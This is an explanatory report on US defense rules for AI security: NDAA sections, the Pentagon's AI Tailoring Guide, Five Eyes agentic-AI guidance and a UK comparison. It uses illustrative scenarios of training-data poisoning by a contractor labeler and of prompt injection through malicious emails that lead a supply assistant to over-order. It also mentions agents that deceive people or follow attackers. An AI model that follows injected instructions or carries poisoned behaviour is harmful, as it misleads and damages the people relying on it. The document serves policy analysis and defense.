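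Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of security practices and then amend its procurement rules so that contractors must follow them. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department, and it protects training data and model parameters as well as code. It must cover data poisoning, insider threats, tampering and theft. For the most capable models, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

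Section 1533 sets up a team under the Pentagon's AI chief to create a standard way of assessing the models the department uses. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models before the department adopts them. *The NDAA*, a legal analysis by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), gives the section's dates.

| Requirement | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment team (1533) | June 1, 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |
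| Department-wide policy (1512) | June 16, 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |
| Status update on contractor rules (1513) | June 16, 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |
| Report on current practices (1512) | August 31, 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |
| Contractor framework and rules (1513) | No date set | Not publicly confirmed |
| Assessment framework (1533) | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment of major AI systems (1533) | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |

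The Pentagon may have met the first four deadlines despite the lack of public confirmation, because Sections 1512 and 1513 require it to inform congressional committees, not the public. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, a commentary published after the June deadline, argues that the contents of the contractor framework matter more than whether the department reports on it. That is fair, but outsiders can't judge the contents until the Pentagon publishes them. The instruction on AI-generated code described earlier is binding and public. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed it on August 31, as Harper reported. It covers software development, which is only part of what Section 1512 requires.

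Another of the act's rules is much easier to apply because an auditor can check compliance from a list of suppliers. Section 1532 bans the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, unless the secretary grants a waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). However, the ban does not address poisoned web text in an American model's training data.

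The contractor rules may take years. Congress told the Pentagon to build them onto existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' security. CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to finalize, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to start in November, and began a review meant to reduce the burden on companies while maintaining security, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

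Until the framework exists, a buyer could write AI security terms into individual contracts. But the 2026 act also required the Pentagon to harmonize its cybersecurity rules by June 2026 and eliminate requirements "unique to single contracts", according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). That should spare companies from conflicting demands, but it may also discourage buyers from adding their own AI security terms.

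### The proposed incident reporting program

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed that the Pentagon keep a central record of AI failures. Under Section 1501 of the draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, staff would have to report incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to a designated official, who would decide whether each one needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. In the most serious category, the system could not stay in operational use until someone had confirmed that the fixes in its correction plan were in place.

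The draft defines an incident by what the AI system did, regardless of the cause. It includes near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. If the brigade's supply-planning assistant reported 140 generator filters instead of 12 and the generators then failed, the clerk would have to report it even if everyone blamed a bad model. This would help because people rarely recognize such attacks. If someone noticed the harm from 30 percent of successful attacks, as in the earlier calculation, and always filed a report, the chance that the official would receive a report of at least one of ten successful attacks would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. The official would still have to work out that it was an attack, but could compare reports from many units.

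The real share would be lower because people hesitate to report their own mistakes. To reduce this reluctance, the draft would protect anyone who reports in good faith, including contractors' employees, from retaliation. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley noted that the draft rules out punishment only "on the basis of that report alone", so a company might still fear that a report would count against it along with other evidence. Wiley also found it unclear who would have to report, and considered the definitions very broad. It knew of no existing federal program that monitors AI incidents comprehensively.

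Every year from 2027 to 2031, the Pentagon would send Congress the number of reports and the main trends, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex. These would be the first regular figures on how often military AI fails, though Congress would not have to publish them.

The program is still a proposal. The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 bill on July 22, and negotiators released a compromise text on December 8, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Negotiators often change or drop sections, so the May draft may differ from the final rule. The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does contain a pilot program for software that automatically monitors the security of data in AI systems. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would have the secretary create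 new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

### How a system gets permission to operate

Every Pentagon system, with or without AI, needs an authorization to operate, in which a senior person called the authorizing official formally accepts the risk of running it. Systems that contractors run for the department also need one.

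The system's owner first estimates how much harm would result if information leaked, was changed without permission or became unavailable. The owner then selects controls, security measures such as logging users' actions or requiring two people to approve a change. After engineers put the controls in place, an assessor tests them and adds the results to a package of evidence. The official can approve the system, refuse it or approve it with conditions. Any remaining weakness goes into a plan with steps for fixing it, and the owner must review the controls at least once a year.

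DoD divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure around it, such as servers, storage and access controls. The infrastructure needs an authorization. The model gets a security assessment instead, under the AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which DoD updated in July 2025. The assessor records where the model came from, how its developer trained it, what software it contains and how it performed in tests. This evidence becomes part of the infrastructure's authorization package.

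Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization, although the official can insist on one if the risk has changed. This lets the department replace an old model quickly, but security then depends heavily on the assessment. If the brigade switched its assistant to a model that followed stray instructions more readily, the servers would be as secure as before, and only a test of the new model would reveal the problem.

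The guide makes officials responsible for accepting security risk but not for the model's performance. Prompt injection makes the two hard to separate. If an assistant orders 400 filters because of a malicious email, it has performed badly and also been attacked. The performance team might test only ordinary emails while the security team scans only the servers, so nobody would test how the assistant handles malicious emails.

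### One threat through the Tailoring Guide

The Tailoring Guide is meant to help owners choose controls for AI. Its tables list threats at each stage of a system's life, from acquisition to monitoring, and the controls to consider. Most of the threats come from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI.

The contractor's labeler in our example altered 90 training records so that the brigade's assistant would report filters as fully stocked. The guide lists this threat under "model poisoning" in the development stage, in which an attacker gains access to the training environment and adds data, changes data or labels, or alters the learning process. It notes that such changes may be hard to detect and that a trigger can activate them later. It recommends securing the training environment through configuration control, identity checks and encryption, and monitoring training so that the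 model learns from the right data.

The next table lists about 200 controls and sub-controls for the development stage as a whole. It marks whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model or both, but does not match controls to threats. An owner worried about the labeler would have to pick out the useful ones:

| Control | How it might help against the labeler | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
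| Personnel screening | The contractor might not hire the labeler | A clean record proves little |
| Separation of duties | A second person checks the labels | The second person may check very few |
| Audit records | An investigator can find every record the labeler changed | Someone has to suspect a problem first |
| Integrity checks | They reveal changes after approval | The labeler made the changes before approval |

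Provenance would help the brigade trace the data to the contractor, but it is in the table for an earlier stage, so an owner who consulted only the development table would miss it.

How much checking a control involves matters as much as whether the control exists. If a training set has 4,500 records, 90 of them false, and a second person rechecks 10 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one false record is about 18 percent. If that person rechecks 100, the chance is about 87 percent. A contractor that rechecks 10 records and one that rechecks 100 could both truthfully report that they separate duties, and the guide sets no minimum number to recheck.

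The guide covers injected instructions less well than poisoning. It lists "injection attacks" among 23 threats to systems in use but does not explain the term, and it does not mention prompt injection, retrieval or agents by name. Its controls for systems in use do include least privilege and limits on where information may flow, which are the basis of the strongest defenses discussed earlier. An owner could build a good set of safeguards from this list, but the guide would give little help to one who does not already understand prompt injection.

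The guide is advisory, calling its tables a "reasonable starting point" and letting owners decide which controls are appropriate and feasible. The duties to obtain an authorization and document unresolved risks come from other, binding policies. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though organizations should use it in annual reviews and, where feasible, during upgrades. This exemption does not cover GenAI.mil, because it opened five months after the guide's latest version.

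### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is better suited to a unit that uses agents. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies wrote it for governments, industry and critical infrastructure operators, but none of them are required to follow it. It groups the risks into five categories.

| Category | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity |
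| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, stale permissions or poor separation between agents |
| Behavior | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, deceives people or follows an attacker |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools |
| Accountability | People can't establish what an agent did or who is responsible |

The agencies' structural scenario describes a failure that no single bug causes. Agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of computing resources. Some then produce false results, which other agents accept as true, and one eventually picks a malicious tool.

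The agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organizations to ask whether a task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping a pointless process may be safer than automating it. For the brigade, an ordinary program that orders filters whenever stock falls below 20 might do most of the job without an agent that could be misled.

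The agencies want organizations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity programs instead of setting up a separate discipline. This makes sense because access control, monitoring and incident response already have staff and budgets. But the agencies acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps, that standards are immature and that controls designed for people don't always work for agents. For example, a yearly review of access rights suits an employee who stays in one job, but not an agent that may acquire a new tool every week.

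### A British comparison

The UK Ministry of Defence sets requirements for AI through an internal directive, Joint Service Publication 936 on dependable AI, issued in November 2024. The directive is binding on the ministry's staff, although Parliament did not enact it. It treats security as one part of dependability, alongside safety, ethics and law, and requires the ministry's main organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. A British supply officer would therefore have a named senior officer to ask about an agent's risks. Because the directive is broad, an organization can satisfy much of it without examining a particular attack such as prompt injection.

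Some non-US rules are narrower and easier to audit. New Zealand's security manual requires agencies to block executable files from secret networks, and an inspector can quickly test this by trying to transfer one. Neither the British directive nor the Tailoring Guide includes a test that simple for whether a model will follow instructions in a hostile email.

### What the rules leave out

The American documents cover the four threats in this reference unevenly.

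| Threat | Section 1512 | Section 1513 | Tailoring Guide | Five Eyes guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Named | Not named | "Injection attacks" only | Named |
| Data poisoning | Indirectly, through tampering and supply chains | Named | Named, with controls | Named |
| Retrieval manipulation | Not named | Not named | Not named | Outside data as a route for injection |
| Excessive agency | Not named | Not named | Least privilege, as for any system | A main category |

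The lists in the two laws are not exhaustive, so the Pentagon could add the missing threats when it writes the policy and framework. It has good reason to add excessive agency, since a unit can reduce that risk itself. Section 1513 can't address this risk because it binds suppliers. For example, a company could fully protect its model against theft and tampering, and a supply officer could still give the assistant permission to change delivery addresses.

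Section 1533 has a different gap. It requires assessments only of systems with at least 500 users a year and exempts those used solely for research or testing, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. They warn that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. The threshold also works poorly for GenAI.mil, which has many little-used agents. Nearly all of them would escape assessment if each counts as a system. If the whole platform counts as one system, a single assessment would cover every agent without examining what any particular agent can do.

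Compliance is also hard to measure. If a rule required that hostile emails succeed less than 1 percent of the time, a tester would need about 300 independent attempts, all of them failing, to show compliance with 95 percent confidence. The result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested. The same model's failure rate can also differ greatly between tests, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a supplier allowed to choose the test could often pick one that gives the result it wants. The Tailoring Guide acknowledges that there is no "one-size-fits-all answer" to which security criteria are sufficient.

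Rules about permissions are much easier to check. An inspector can find out whether the assistant can change a delivery address, whether the ordering software checks the clerk's rights at every call, and whether the log records the email that led to an order. These controls do not show that the model resists injection, but they limit what an attacker could gain. Until better tests exist, binding rules would do more good by requiring such controls than by setting a maximum attack success rate.

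Checking AI systems also requires staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a GAO finding that the office that has overseen the Pentagon's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. The office's work extends beyond security, and other offices authorize systems, so the figure doesn't measure the department's whole capacity. The 2026 act protects some capacity outside that office. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing without first giving Congress a certification.

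### Do such rules slow adoption?

Pentagon leaders have made speed a priority. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to update its procurement so it could quickly adopt the most advanced models. Wiley argues that broad reporting duties could make contractors reluctant to share unfinished models with the government.

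Delay can also make systems less secure. Newer models often resist injection much better, so a long review that keeps an older model in service may do more harm than the flaws it finds would. If companies replace a model every six months, a six-week review takes up nearly a quarter of the time before the next one arrives. The first assessments under Section 1533 are not due until 2028, and by then the department will probably have replaced most of the models it uses today.

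Congress anticipated the objection that security requirements could slow development. Section 1513 directs the secretary to weigh any delay against the security benefits and to fit the requirements to each contractor's work. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud systems, which addresses delay without removing any checks. The Tailoring Guide encourages organizations to share evidence so that a second unit adopting the same system does not have to repeat every test.

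The objection is strongest against requirements that make a small office document hundreds of controls for an assistant that only summarizes public reports. It is weak against a cap on order size or a fixed delivery address, because a programmer can add either in a day and both keep working when the model changes. Incident reports would take staff time, but a warning from one unit could prevent the same failure in hundreds of others. The Pentagon could therefore approve new models quickly but expand what agents may do with them much more slowly.
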